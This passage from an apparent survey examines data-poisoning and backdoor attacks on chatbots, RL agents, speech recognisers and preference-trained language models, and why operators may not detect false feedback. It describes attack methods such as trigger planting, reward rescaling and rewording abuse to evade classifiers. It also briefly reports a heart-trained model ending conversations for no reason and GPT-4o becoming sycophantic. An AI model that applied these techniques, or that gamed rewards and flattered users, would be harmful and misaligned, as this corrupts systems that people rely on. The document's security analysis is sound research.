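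| None | 0% | 0.6% | 0.04% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9.6% | 0.2% | 4.6% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 37.8% | 2.7% | 24.4% |
| 30% | 22.0% | 60.5% | 7.6% | 40.1% |

A small amount of poison mainly changed how the chatbots responded to people who were already abusive, and it took far more to make them abusive towards polite users. The attack also worked better when the abuse fitted the conversation. When the agents used random abusive tweets, attacking 30 per cent of conversations made only 1.5 per cent of DD-BART's replies to ordinary input toxic. The true toxicity rates are probably all somewhat higher, because the classifier used to measure them missed about a third of toxic comments in its own tests.

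The first column gives percentages of conversations, not users. Weeks and colleagues did not model individual accounts, so their results can't show how many malicious users an attack would need.

The researchers also planted backdoors by having the malicious agent say something harmless that contained a trigger word, wait for the chatbot's answer, and then reply with abuse. After an attack on 10 per cent of conversations, DD-BART gave toxic replies to 74.8 per cent of inputs containing the trigger and 1.3 per cent of those without it. With BlenderBot, the trigger worked only 2.2 per cent of the time when the abuse was varied, even after an attack on 30 per cent of conversations. More repetitive abuse raised this to 99.5 per cent, but an operator would spot repeated phrases more easily.

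Weeks and colleagues tested three defences, all of which depend on a classifier that recognises toxic language:

- The operator removes toxic examples before training.
- The operator also generates 20 possible replies at each turn and rejects the toxic ones.
- The operator labels training examples as clean or toxic, then requests a clean reply when the chatbot is in use.

Against the heaviest attack in the table, these defences cut DD-BART's rate of toxic replies to toxic input from 60.5 per cent to between 5.4 and 10.9 per cent. These figures may overstate the defences' success, because most of the tests used the same classifier to filter the data and to measure the result, so abuse it missed in filtering could also be missed in the measurement.

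The defences were less effective when the attacker replaced words with synonyms until a different classifier no longer detected the abuse. For these tests, the researchers retrained the classifier used to measure toxicity so that it could detect reworded abuse. With the defences in place, between 18.2 and 36.7 per cent of DD-BART's replies to toxic input were toxic, compared with 56.8 per cent with no defence. DD-BART's trigger, which had almost stopped working under the defences, worked between 13.4 and 47.5 per cent of the time after rewording. BlenderBot's trigger still worked less than 4 per cent of the time.

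*Optimus* (2025), a later study of toxicity in chatbots, also tests BlenderBot but gives the attacker more control. It inserts toxic pairs of context and reply directly into the training data, so the attacker does not have to draw the chatbot into a conversation. Some inserted replies agree with a toxic remark, and a filter that detects only insults could miss them.

Neither study shows that false conversations would corrupt a task assistant's choice of actions. As with Tay, the attackers supplied sentences to imitate. A task assistant's dialogue policy chooses from a fixed set of actions, and customers' sentences are not examples of those actions, so imitating them would not teach the assistant which action to choose. To change the policy, attackers would still have to influence its rewards or the data the assistant uses to identify what users want.

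Harmful actions are also harder to filter than abusive language. A classifier can often recognise abuse from the words alone. Turning up the heating is wrong only when the user asked for something else, so a filter can't detect the error by examining the action alone.

### Triggers planted through rewards

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a system trained by reinforcement learning without giving it examples to imitate. In *TrojDRL* (2019), Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues did this to programs learning to play six Atari video games. During training, they occasionally added a patch of 3 × 3 pixels to a corner of the screen. Whenever the patch was present, they replaced the game's reward with 1 if the program chose the attacker's preferred action and −1 otherwise.

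The researchers altered as few as 20,000 of 80 million training screens, or 0.025 per cent. Across the games, the poisoned programs chose the attacker's action 99 to 100 per cent of the time when the patch appeared. Without the patch, they played about as well as normal programs. In Breakout, they lasted an average of 621 to 741 screens before losing a life, compared with 613 for a normal program, a difference well within the variation between attempts. With the patch, they lasted only 20 to 26 screens.

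Such a small share was enough because the patch appeared only when the attacker added it, so all the data containing the patch was poisoned.

In the strongest version of the attack, the attacker also forced the program to take certain actions during training. A weaker attacker, who altered only the screens and rewards, did about as well in Breakout. Kiourti and colleagues compare this weaker attacker to someone who supplies a corrupted training environment, and a user simulator serves as the training environment for a dialogue policy. But their attacker tampered with the environment directly, which would require more access than adding false conversations to the log an operator uses to build a simulator.

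Fixed rewards of 1 and −1 don't always work when later rewards are large. For example, an attacker might want the assistant to end the conversation whenever a trigger is present. Ending it earns 1, while continuing earns −1 but leads to a successful turn worth 19. Discounting reduces that 19 to 18.8, so continuing is worth 17.8 and the assistant will still continue.

In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) prove that this problem can defeat attacks with fixed rewards and propose a way around it. Their attacker waits until an episode is over, estimates how much reward followed each altered step, and subtracts that amount from the step's reward. In the example, the reward for continuing becomes −1 − 18.8 = −19.8. Adding the 18.8 from later success brings the total value of continuing back to −1, below the 1 for ending the conversation. The attacker also adjusts the reward one step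 earlier, so that the altered step does not change the value of the ordinary situations before it.

The researchers tested this method on two Atari games, car racing, highway merging, robot navigation and Bitcoin trading. The trigger produced the attacker's action 100 per cent of the time in all six. Without the trigger, the poisoned programs earned on average at least 96.5 per cent of a normal program's return, although results for some tasks varied widely between runs. A version of TrojDRL that could not force actions succeeded 99.8 per cent of the time in Breakout but only 57.2 per cent in highway merging. In car racing, that version also reduced the program's return to 26.6 per cent of normal when the trigger was absent.

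The attacks again needed little altered data. In highway merging, altering 0.25 per cent of the training steps was enough for the attack to succeed more than 95 per cent of the time. In the trading task, the share fell as low as 0.0006 per cent, because the attacker stopped altering data whenever the trigger already worked every time.

The main limitation Rathbun and colleagues acknowledge is that the false rewards can become very large. In the dialogue example, the false reward is −19.8, while the lowest normal reward for a turn is −1, so an operator who checked for impossible rewards would find it. If the software rejected such values, the attacker would have to return to smaller changes, which might not outweigh the later success.

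Both attacks also require access to the training process, so they model an insider better than a caller. A caller could still repeat an unusual phrase and follow it with false feedback, which few honest users would contradict. But if the dialogue policy receives only summary features, a phrase that leaves them unchanged can't act as a trigger. A language model that reads the whole conversation lacks this protection, as does the speech software that processes the sound before the policy.

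### Errors introduced before the policy

A good policy can still choose the wrong action if it receives a misinterpreted command. Li Xinyuan, Joshi and colleagues (2024), in *Clean Label Attacks against SLU Systems*, demonstrated this on a system that converts short spoken commands directly into an action, an object and a location. They trained it to interpret "activate" as "deactivate" whenever a car horn sounded during the command. An otherwise reliable assistant might then switch the heating off when someone asks to turn it on.

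The simplest version of the attack adds the horn to recordings of "activate" and changes their labels to "deactivate". Anyone who listened to the recordings could notice the mismatch. The clean-label version leaves every label correct, and works in three steps:

1. The attacker selects recordings of "deactivate".
2. The attacker adds faint noise that makes a similar model, trained separately, interpret them as "activate".
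3. The attacker adds the horn.

The system now interprets the words in these recordings as "activate", but the recordings are still labelled "deactivate". During training, it therefore learns to use the horn as evidence for "deactivate".

| Eligible recordings altered | Labels changed | Labels correct, random recordings | Labels correct, recordings chosen for difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94.7% | 21.0% | 79.5% |
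| 10% | 99.7% | 97.0% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 97.6% | 94.3% | 99.7% |

The last three columns show how often the horn changed the meaning as intended. For the clean-label attacks, "eligible" recordings are those of "deactivate", so 10 per cent of them is less than the 10 per cent of all training data stated in the paper's abstract. For the last column, the researchers selected the recordings that were hardest for the separate model to classify, since these needed the least noise to make them look like "activate".

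When Li Xinyuan and colleagues altered only 1.5 per cent of eligible recordings, their best success rate was 99.3 per cent. This was partly luck, because the average fell to 71.7 per cent when they repeated the experiment ten times with different random starting points. With 10 per cent altered, the average was 93.5 per cent and no run fell below 87.9 per cent. The system still interpreted commands without the horn reliably, with errors in no more than about 1.5 per cent of the actions, objects and locations.

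The researchers also tried two defences developed in other work for a different kind of audio attack. When the attacker had altered 10 per cent of eligible recordings, a detector that removed suspicious recordings cut the attack's success rate from 99.8 to 1.1 per cent. Removing noise from all the recordings was less effective. At the same level of poisoning, the trigger still worked 46.9 per cent of the time on average over ten runs, probably because the noise removal did not remove the horn. The attacker did not know about either defence and did not try to evade it.

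*VenoMave* shows that poisoning can also work without a trigger sound, by targeting one particular recording. To make a newly trained recogniser transcribe a recorded "eight" as "nine", the attacker alters training recordings of "nine" until the recogniser's internal representations of them surround that of the target. The target recording is unaltered, so it contains nothing unusual to detect when the attacker plays it.

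The attack worked on 26 of 30 targets after altering an average of 25 seconds of audio, or 0.17 per cent of a collection more than four hours long. Accuracy on other recordings fell only slightly, from 98.8 to 97.8 per cent. The success rate stayed at 86.7 per cent when the victim used a different neural network and trained it on different speakers, apart from those in the poisoned recordings. When the researchers simulated playing the target through a loudspeaker in a room, the attack succeeded up to 73.3 per cent of the time. Human listeners transcribed more than 85 per cent of the poisoned recordings correctly, so a manual check of the labels would probably miss most of them.

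VenoMave's main experiments used a vocabulary of 11 words. The attack changes the interpretation of a single recording, so a homeowner who said "eight" normally would not be affected. The car horn is more dangerous in this respect because it works on commands from many speakers. Neither experiment included a dialogue manager, so it is unclear how often a confirming question would catch the error. The policy would ask one only if the corrupted interpretation had low enough confidence.

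Corrupted speech software could also lead honest users to mistrain the policy. Someone who asks to activate the heating and finds it off will complain. If the reward estimator's only record of the request is that the assistant heard "deactivate" and switched the heating off, it will penalise an action that was right for that interpretation. In the earlier example, complaints had to make up about 39 per cent of the ratings for the correct action before the policy favoured declining. Mishearings caused by an occasional car horn would not produce that many complaints, but a recogniser that regularly misheard a common phrase might.

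## False feedback to assistants built on language models

A learned dialogue policy chooses from a fixed list of actions, but a language model can produce almost any text. False feedback could therefore change what an assistant states as fact, as well as which command it carries out. Attackers can also often get a language model to give a wrong answer by asking for one, and then praise that answer, so they don't have to wait for the assistant to make a mistake.

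### From a comparison to a trained model

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then usually to imitate good replies. Next, they train it on preference data to give the kinds of replies people prefer. Each record typically contains a request, a preferred reply and a rejected one. Some methods instead use ratings of single replies, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. As Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) explain in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, it has two stages. Developers first train a reward model, which gives every reply a score *r*. The scores have to predict which of two replies people will choose:

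P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose someone says "turn off the heating". The assistant can switch it off (reply A) or wrongly say that it is already off (reply B). If 90 per cent of honest raters prefer A, A's score settles about 2.2 points above B's. B scores higher once attackers who always choose it supply more than 44 per cent of the comparisons. The earlier formula for the poisoned share gives the same threshold, with a value gap of 0.8 on a scale of width 1.

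In the second stage, the language model generates replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation, or PPO. A false comparison affects this stage only through the reward model. But the reward model also scores replies that nobody has compared, so its mistakes can affect replies to similar requests.

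Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, has no separate reward model. It adjusts the language model until the model's own probabilities fit the comparisons, by minimising

−log σ( β [ log π(A)/π₀(A) − log π(B)/π₀(B) ] )

for each pair in which people preferred A. Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives a reply, π₀ is the probability before this training, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the previous formula. A false comparison directly makes the wrong reply more likely. DPO also gives more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. Once honest data has taught the model to prefer A, a false vote for B therefore has more influence than another honest vote for A.

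The constant β sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour, and RLHF has an equivalent. If 55 per cent of raters prefer one of two replies, training that fits the comparisons exactly would in theory multiply the odds of that reply over the other by 7.4 when β is 0.1, but only by 1.5 when β is 0.5. Real training stops well before that point, but Pathmanathan and colleagues still found that poisoning worked better at lower values of β.

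### An attacker who can only prompt and rate

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a user with no special access can change what a model tells other people. The attacker chooses the prompt and the rating, but the model writes every reply.

The attacker asks the model to pick at random between a true statement and a false one, and approves the false one when it appears. For this to work, the model must sometimes give the false statement, or the attacker has nothing to approve. But if it always does, approval teaches it little. GPT-5 gave the false statement in 43 per cent of trials. At that rate, an attacker would need about 230 prompts to collect 100 false statements.

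Most of the training experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and the researchers checked the results on Qwen 2.5-7B. They trained Zephyr with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons because it learns from individual responses rated good or bad. The standard training set had 2,000 examples, of which 200 were poisoned. The other 1,800 came from a public collection of ordinary preference data.

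One attack aimed to instil a belief in the "wag", an invented African animal. Before the attack, the model chose the false statement about wags in 5 per cent of two-option questions. Afterwards it did so in 51 per cent, or 65 per cent if the attacker's prompts also included the question "What is a wag?" Guessing would produce 50 per cent, so the attack without that question mostly removed the model's preference for the true statement. Adding the question created a preference for the false one.

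The attack also affected subjects the model already knew something about. After the attack, the model chose the false version of financial headlines, such as one reporting a 9 per cent fall in the S&P 500 share index, 80.7 per cent of the time, up from 34 per cent. The third target was computer code that skips a security check when connecting to a website, which the attacked model wrote in 60 per cent of open-ended coding tasks. The model's score on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning barely changed in any of these experiments, so that kind of test would not have revealed the attack.

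When Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 poisoned examples of financial news with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headline 73 per cent of the time. They conclude that the attack's success depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their percentage of the total. They attribute this to the ordinary feedback being about other things, so that it did little to cancel the false ratings.

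Attackers supplied only 1 per cent of the training examples, but probably almost all of those about the false headlines. This fits the earlier distinction between the share of all feedback and the share of feedback on a particular situation. An obscure subject is like the rare greenhouse command, because attackers can supply most of the feedback on it. The experiment doesn't show that 100 false ratings would outweigh 10,000 honest ones on the same question.

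The results were much weaker when the model had to answer open questions about wags or financial news. With up to 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000, it went back to its original answers. A preliminary experiment with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000 produced false answers only 16 per cent of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that training a model to contradict facts it has learned is harder than training it to favour something it can already do, such as writing insecure code.

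Preference training itself can teach a model to answer open questions with falsehoods. When the researchers put false replies to plain questions directly into the training data, the model repeated the falsehoods in 93 per cent of open-ended tests and 97 per cent of two-option tests. An ordinary user can't insert replies this way. The model writes the false statement only in response to the attacker's unusual request, and what it learns from that exchange carries over imperfectly to normal questions.

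The effect was far smaller with DPO than with KTO, although Hillel and colleagues call the two results comparable. With DPO, 200 poisoned examples out of 2,000 produced an effect of 11 per cent on two-option questions about fictional animals and 5 per cent on open ones. The experiment supports the claim that the weakness is not unique to KTO, but does not show that it is equally serious with other training methods.

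The researchers simulated the users' logs and assigned the ratings themselves. They did not submit false feedback to a commercial service, where the provider might limit ratings per account or discard strange prompts. One person could easily give a few hundred ratings, but it is unknown whether all of them would reach the training data.

### Editing the comparisons

Other researchers assume that the attacker can alter preference data directly, for example as a contractor who supplies it. In *PoisonBench* (2024), Fu, Sharma and colleagues compared 22 language models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, mostly trained with DPO. The trigger in their main tests was an ordinary question, "What do you think?", at the end of the user's request.

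One attack rewrote preferred replies to mention a brand, a politician or a political issue. The other swapped preferred and rejected replies to make the model, for example, less helpful or less truthful when the trigger was present. Pathmanathan and colleagues also swapped replies, but aimed to make the model generally harmful. They used three models of about 7 billion parameters and a collection of 42,537 comparisons.

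| Attack | Training | Share poisoned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues, inserted names | DPO | 3% | With the trigger, models mentioned the names 0.7 to 82 percentage points more often, depending on the model |
| Fu and colleagues, swapped replies | DPO | 5% | Average quality fell by 13 to 33 points on an automatic scale |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, random pairs with a trigger | DPO | 4–5% | Harmful replies when the trigger was present |
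| Pathmanathan and colleagues, selected pairs with a trigger | DPO | 0.5% | About as harmful as with 4% of random pairs, after five passes through the data |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, selected pairs without a trigger | DPO | 25% | About as harmful as with 50% of random pairs |

Poisoning 0.5 per cent of the pairs, about 212, had roughly the same effect as poisoning 4 per cent at random, about 1,700, because Pathmanathan and colleagues chose which pairs to alter. They first trained a model on clean data and identified the comparisons it had learned most strongly. Swapping the replies in those pairs created the largest errors, and DPO gives large errors more weight. The attack requires access to the training data and a similar model, which an ordinary user doesn't have. The most influential pairs also differed between models. Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B shared 22 per cent of their top pairs,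 while Llama 2 7B shared almost none with either.

Pathmanathan and colleagues report that in earlier work with PPO, choosing pairs by the difference in their scores did not make poisoning more efficient. They suspect that PPO's two stages protect it, because the attacker has to corrupt a reward model that then trains the language model. With randomly chosen pairs, DPO and PPO were about equally vulnerable, both needing around 4 to 5 per cent of the data to be poisoned. The comparison therefore doesn't show that DPO is less safe than PPO against someone who gives careless or unplanned false ratings.

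The reward-model stage is also vulnerable to carefully selected false feedback. *SAFER* (2025) cites work by Wu and colleagues in which attackers manipulated reward models by reversing only 0.3 per cent of the preferences. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, an attack on DPO needs at least some multiple of the number of false comparisons needed for an attack on RLHF. The multiple depends on the task and the data, so the result doesn't rank the two methods in general.

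Fu and colleagues also compared DPO with four variants on one model, Llama-2-7b. Under attack, quality fell by an average of 30.0 points with DPO and between 27.6 and 28.6 with three of the variants. The fourth, IPO, did best at 22.7, possibly because it fits individual comparisons less closely. One of the three that barely helped, rDPO, allows for noisy preferences. It probably fails here because the attackers' errors are consistent instead of random. Su and colleagues' reward estimator is also weak against consistent errors.

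The choice of model made a larger difference. In the name-insertion test, the trigger raised the average frequency of the names by 82 percentage points in Qwen-1.5-14b and by less than one point in Yi-1.5-9b. Larger models were more vulnerable in some model families and less vulnerable in others. Results also varied by target within a single model: with the same share of poisoned data, the frequency of mentions in Llama-3-8b rose by 86 percentage points for Trump and by only 6 for Tesla.

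Fu and colleagues varied the share of poisoned data from 0.01 to 5 per cent and found that the logarithm of a name's frequency rose linearly with it. For Tesla in Llama-3-8b, each extra percentage point of poisoned data multiplied the frequency by about 4.2. They conclude that even very little poison can have a substantial effect. But in this case small amounts had little effect, and most of the increase came as the poisoned share rose from 3 to 5 per cent. On their fitted line, the frequency is only 0.25 per cent when 1 per cent of the data is poisoned, 4.5 per cent when 3 per cent is, and 79 per cent when 5 per cent is.

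### Why 250 documents don't settle the question

The best-known recent result on poisoning language models concerns an earlier stage of training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added documents to the training data in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish, so that the models would produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

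With 250 such documents, the attack worked on models of every size, although the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. The number of documents needed therefore stayed roughly constant as the training set grew, which contradicted the assumption that larger training sets dilute an attack.

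Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example replies. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger and to refuse the rest. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

In these experiments the attacker wrote the text for the model to imitate. A user who gives ratings can only make the model's own replies more or less likely, and the results of Hillel and colleagues on open questions show how much that can weaken an attack. Souly and colleagues did not test preference data, reward models or reinforcement learning, so their results do not show that 250 false ratings could corrupt any assistant.

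Their clean data also rarely contradicted the poisoned examples, because only the attacker used the trigger, as with the patch in the Atari experiments. In the fine-tuning experiment, the extra clean examples were harmless requests, and the number of refusals always equalled the number of poisoned replies. Honest feedback on a common command would contradict false ratings, so an attacker should need more false ratings as the amount of honest feedback grows.

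It is also unclear whether the planted behaviour would survive until release. In a related experiment, the researchers taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They did not put the models through the later training stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant.

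### Training on live reactions

Attackers can influence a released assistant through ratings only if its provider trains on those ratings. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe a system at Meta that does this. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can hold down on a message and add a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. They do this for about one message in 1,000.

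The researchers collected a million examples and increased the proportion with hearts to 10 per cent. They trained a reward model to predict from the conversation whether a reply would receive a heart. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on three rewards: this prediction, a helpfulness score and a safety score. Models trained on experts' judgements produced the last two.

Han and colleagues tested the resulting models on real users, with at least a million prompts for each version.

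| Weight on predicted hearts | Increase in hearts | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 28% | 2.8% |

The increase in goodbyes was unintended. People often add a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Training for hearts therefore rewarded goodbyes, and the most heavily trained version sometimes ended conversations for no reason or said goodbye at every turn. Its helpfulness score also fell by 16 per cent.

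An attacker could try to create a similar correlation on purpose. At one heart per 1,000 messages, the 100,000 hearts in the training set correspond to about 100 million messages. A phrase as common as "bye" would appear in 720,000 of them and normally receive about 720 hearts. Roughly 720 false hearts would make it twice as popular as average. If the researchers reached 100,000 by copying examples, the original collection was smaller and fewer false hearts would be enough. This estimate is rough because Han and colleagues did not test an attack, and a different phrase might not spread in the same way.

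The design used by Han and colleagues offers some protection against harmful replies, because the safety reward would penalise them, but less against plausible falsehoods. They report that the model that predicted hearts was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones. They knew that some feedback was adversarial but left it in the training data, partly because a safety filter they had tried made little difference.

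Like Meta, OpenAI has trained on users' ratings. Hillel and colleagues cite the company's account of how GPT-4o became sycophantic in 2025 as an example of a provider updating its model with such feedback.

### Learning from the next message

Several methods published in 2026 train language models on what users say after a reply, so the attacker's words could matter more than any rating.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a training method that needs no ratings, reward model or preference data. It takes a past reply and calculates how likely the model would have been to write each word had it already seen the user's next message. Words that become less likely in hindsight were probably mistakes, and training moves the model towards the probabilities calculated with hindsight.

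Suppose the assistant correctly switches the heating off and an attacker says, "No, I said up." After that reply, the model would probably rate "off" as a poor choice and "up" as a better one. A thumbs-down only discourages the original action, but the false correction also supplies a replacement. Its effect depends largely on whether the model treats it as true. The model might discount a correction that contradicts a clear transcript, but the user of a voice assistant could plausibly be correcting a misheard word.

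*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that a user's message may call for several changes that apply in different circumstances, or may provide no reliable basis for any lasting change. It proposes a method meant to limit each change to the situations that the feedback supports. If the method works, a false correction about heating shouldn't affect lights or music. The attacker could still change the response about heating, because feedback can be clear about its scope and still be false.

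Other systems turn experience into written lessons. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026), a model extracts general knowledge from many conversations, and training builds this knowledge into its parameters. The improved model goes back into use and collects more conversations. A false lesson could therefore influence the conversations the model learns from next, as a bad rewrite could in Alexa's query rewriter.

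*Learning on the Job* (2026) leaves the model's parameters unchanged and gives it a memory. In its weakest form, the feedback after each task is a single bit indicating whether the system succeeded. The first experiment derived this bit from the correct answer, to test whether such a signal is enough to learn from, separately from how noisy real feedback would be. An attacker who could falsify the bit would corrupt the memory instead of the model. This should be easier to repair if someone can identify the false memory, because deleting it doesn't require retraining.

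*Learning through Discernment* (2026) examines when a small language model gets better or worse by learning from users' implicit reactions while it works. The system has to interpret each reaction before it can learn from it. If such a model ran separately on each household's device, the main threat would be false feedback from visitors and family members, as with a separate policy for each home.

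### What carries over to voice

The survey *WavChat* (2024) described research on aligning spoken dialogue models through preference training as "virtually absent". By 2026 several groups had done this, but they used prepared data instead of customers' reactions.

*Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* starts from about 300 hours of recorded telephone conversations between people. A model generated ten possible replies for each turn, and automatic judgements turned these into 165,700 preference pairs. *SDiaReward* (2026) trains a reward model on 11,000 pairs of spoken dialogues to judge both what an assistant says and how natural it sounds. *Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adapts written instructions and replies to teach a model to answer in natural spoken Japanese. A caller cannot submit a false preference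 to any of these data sets. Only people who supply or process the data could poison them.

A false preference might also have unexpected effects on a model that produces its own speech. One preference covers a whole reply, which contains many small units of sound, so it gives little information about which ones to change. *WavAlign* addresses this by letting preferences affect only the content of the reply and training the voice separately on examples. With that design, false preferences would be more likely to change what the assistant says than how it sounds.

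If a provider did train a voice assistant on live reactions, an attacker could still ask it to choose between two statements, as in the attack of Hillel and colleagues. The question works as well aloud as in writing, but the attacker would have to signal approval by saying "thanks" or following the suggestion. Suppose the system interprets these signals correctly 70 per cent of the time and as disapproval the rest of the time. The errors would cancel some of the correct readings, leaving a net gain of 0.4 ratings per attempt. To match 100 clear ratings, the attacker would need to approve 250 false answers, which would take about 580 conversations if the assistant gave false answers at GPT-5's rate. An automated speaker holding one conversation a minute could do this in under ten hours.

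That calculation covers only the collection of feedback. The 100 ratings changed the answers to two-option questions, and people rarely ask a voice assistant to choose between two prepared statements. False facts are therefore a less convincing threat to voice assistants than the headline results suggest. An attack on device commands may be more like the insecure-code attack, because the assistant can already turn the heating up or down and the attacker only has to change which it is more likely to do. Even so, feedback from honest users would protect common commands better than rare ones.

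Some voice assistants may also be vulnerable through a text app. If a provider uses the same language model for a smart speaker and a text app, and trains it on ratings from the app, an attacker can type prompts and submit false ratings of the responses. Those ratings would provide a clear reward signal, even though people affected through the speaker never see a rating button.

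## Why operators may not notice

False feedback is difficult for an operator to recognize as it arrives, because honest users also complain, repeat themselves and interrupt. The policy's later wrong responses are also difficult to notice, because they may affect a command too rare to change any average the operator watches.

### Complaints with many possible causes

The attacker's correction in the earlier example, "No, I said up", would be honest if the person had said "up" and the speech recogniser had got it wrong. The transcript is identical in both cases, so an investigator would need the recording to tell them apart.

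Repeated requests are just as ambiguous. *Predicting Causes of Reformulation in Intelligent Assistants* (Sano, Kaji and Sassano, 2017) sampled 1,000 pairs of similar requests that users of a commercial Japanese assistant made within 30 minutes of each other. One of the assistant's developers listened to the recordings and looked for the cause of each second request. In 38.7 per cent of pairs, nothing had gone wrong. For example, people had asked about today's weather and then tomorrow's, or turned Wi-Fi on and then off. Speech recognition had failed in 31.7 per cent of pairs and language understanding in 17.3 per cent. An attacker who follows "turn off the heating" with "turn up the heating" would therefore produce a very common type of pair.

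Interruptions are also hard to interpret. *SpokenUS* (2026), which describes a simulated user for spoken systems, cites an estimate that people interrupt up to 25 per cent of responses. Some want to correct a mistake, some haven't understood, and others have heard enough.

Some honest households also have constant trouble. *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (2024) followed older people at home for a month. About 20 per cent of their functional requests broke down, and a retry resolved only 6.5 per cent. They did not clearly get better at resolving errors over the four weeks. Software that searches for unusual numbers of complaints might flag a household like this as suspicious.

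Combining several signals into one score can remove what little evidence there was about the cause. *TRACE* (2026), a method for finding faults in AI agents from their conversations, gives each sign of dissatisfaction a weight. A thumbs-down, a failed database query and an abrupt end to the session each have a weight of 1, while less direct signs, such as rephrasing, have 0.8 or 0.5. The session's score is

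c = max(weight × confidence)

where the confidence is how sure the software is that the sign is present. A session goes on to the search for a root cause if it scores at least 0.7 or contains any of the direct signs. If rephrasing counts as a strong indirect sign and the software is 90 per cent confident of it, the session scores 0.72 whether or not the user was sincere.

Human reviewers can also struggle to find the cause of a customer's dissatisfaction. *A Scalable Framework for Learning From Implicit User Feedback* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes how Alexa's language understanding learned from signs of dissatisfaction. Twelve annotators examined 1,000 requests that had apparently left customers dissatisfied, to decide which part of the system was responsible. They agreed 71.3 per cent of the time. They couldn't determine a cause for 31.1 per cent of all the requests and 60 per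 cent of the device-control requests, usually because they lacked context. The categories did not include deliberate deception. A false complaint about a correct action would probably have been classed as "bad response", meaning that Alexa understood the request but failed to satisfy the customer, or as undetermined.

Park and colleagues filtered the complaints before training on them, keeping those that a model could predict from the features of the request. This reduces random noise and focuses training on failures that follow a repeated pattern. But attackers who always complain about the same command also produce such a pattern, so the filter might keep their complaints and discard some honest ones.

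### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose an operator nevertheless builds a detector for malicious dialogues, perhaps based on their wording or on each account's history. The assistant has 1,000,000 dialogues a week, of which 350 are malicious, enough to outweigh 1,000 honest ratings in the earlier heating example. We use invented rates for the detector, which catches 90 per cent of the malicious dialogues and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the honest ones.

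| | Dialogues | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 350 | 315 |
| Honest | 999,650 | 9,997 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,312 |

Only about 3 per cent of the alarms are correct. The detector makes few mistakes on either kind of dialogue, but there are more than 2,800 honest dialogues for every malicious one, so wrongly flagging even 1 per cent of them produces far more false alarms than correct ones. For half the alarms to be correct, the detector would have to flag no more than about one honest dialogue in 3,200.

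This may be acceptable if the operator only discards the flagged dialogues from the training data. Doing so removes 1 per cent of the honest examples and nine-tenths of the false ones. In the heating example, 35 false ratings would remain against about 990 honest ones, far too few to change the preference.

False alarms do more harm if they fall mainly on honest complaints, which resemble the attackers' dialogues most closely. If 5 per cent of honest dialogues end in a complaint and all the false alarms are among them, the filter discards one honest complaint in five. The policy then has fewer chances to learn from its real mistakes.

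Suspending accounts on the same evidence would be much worse. Almost 10,000 honest dialogues a week would lead to a suspension, and the people affected could lose control of their lights or heating. If the detector's errors were random, even a household with only one dialogue a week would have a 41 per cent chance of a false alarm within a year. Bispham raises the same concern that future defences against mistraining might misclassify legitimate users as bots.

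The operator could wait for several alarms from the same account before acting. After 20 malicious dialogues, an attacker's account would have triggered about 18 alarms, while most honest accounts with 20 dialogues would have triggered none. But real errors would not be random, so a household that the assistant often mishears could trigger alarms week after week. Attackers could also avoid the rule by using each account only once or twice.

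### Harm that appears later and in few places

False feedback does not affect other users until the operator updates the policy. Kachuee and colleagues replaced their skill router every week and trained most versions on the previous two weeks of traffic. On that schedule, one false complaint could influence two successive routers, and the customers it harmed might not complain until after the attacker had finished. An engineer who read the records of their dialogues would find honest complaints about real mistakes, but nothing that referred to the attacker's dialogues.

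Many of those customers may never object. Sano and colleagues found that people seldom rephrased a request when the assistant said it could not perform the action. Unsupported actions accounted for only 1.4 per cent of the errors behind the reformulations, compared with 14 per cent of all errors in a study of another assistant. They conclude that people tend to give up instead. If attackers taught an assistant to decline "turn off the heating", many people would probably walk to the thermostat instead of asking again, and software that counts repeated requests would miss most of the harm.

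Averages can hide the failure of a rare command. If one request in 1,000 concerns a particular command, and that command goes from always working to never working, overall success falls by 0.1 percentage points. Kachuee and colleagues accepted a drop of 0.13 points in estimated reward, from 93.88 to 93.75 per cent, in their fourth router. Reward and success are different measures, so the comparison is rough, but a drop of that size could easily include the complete failure of a rare command.

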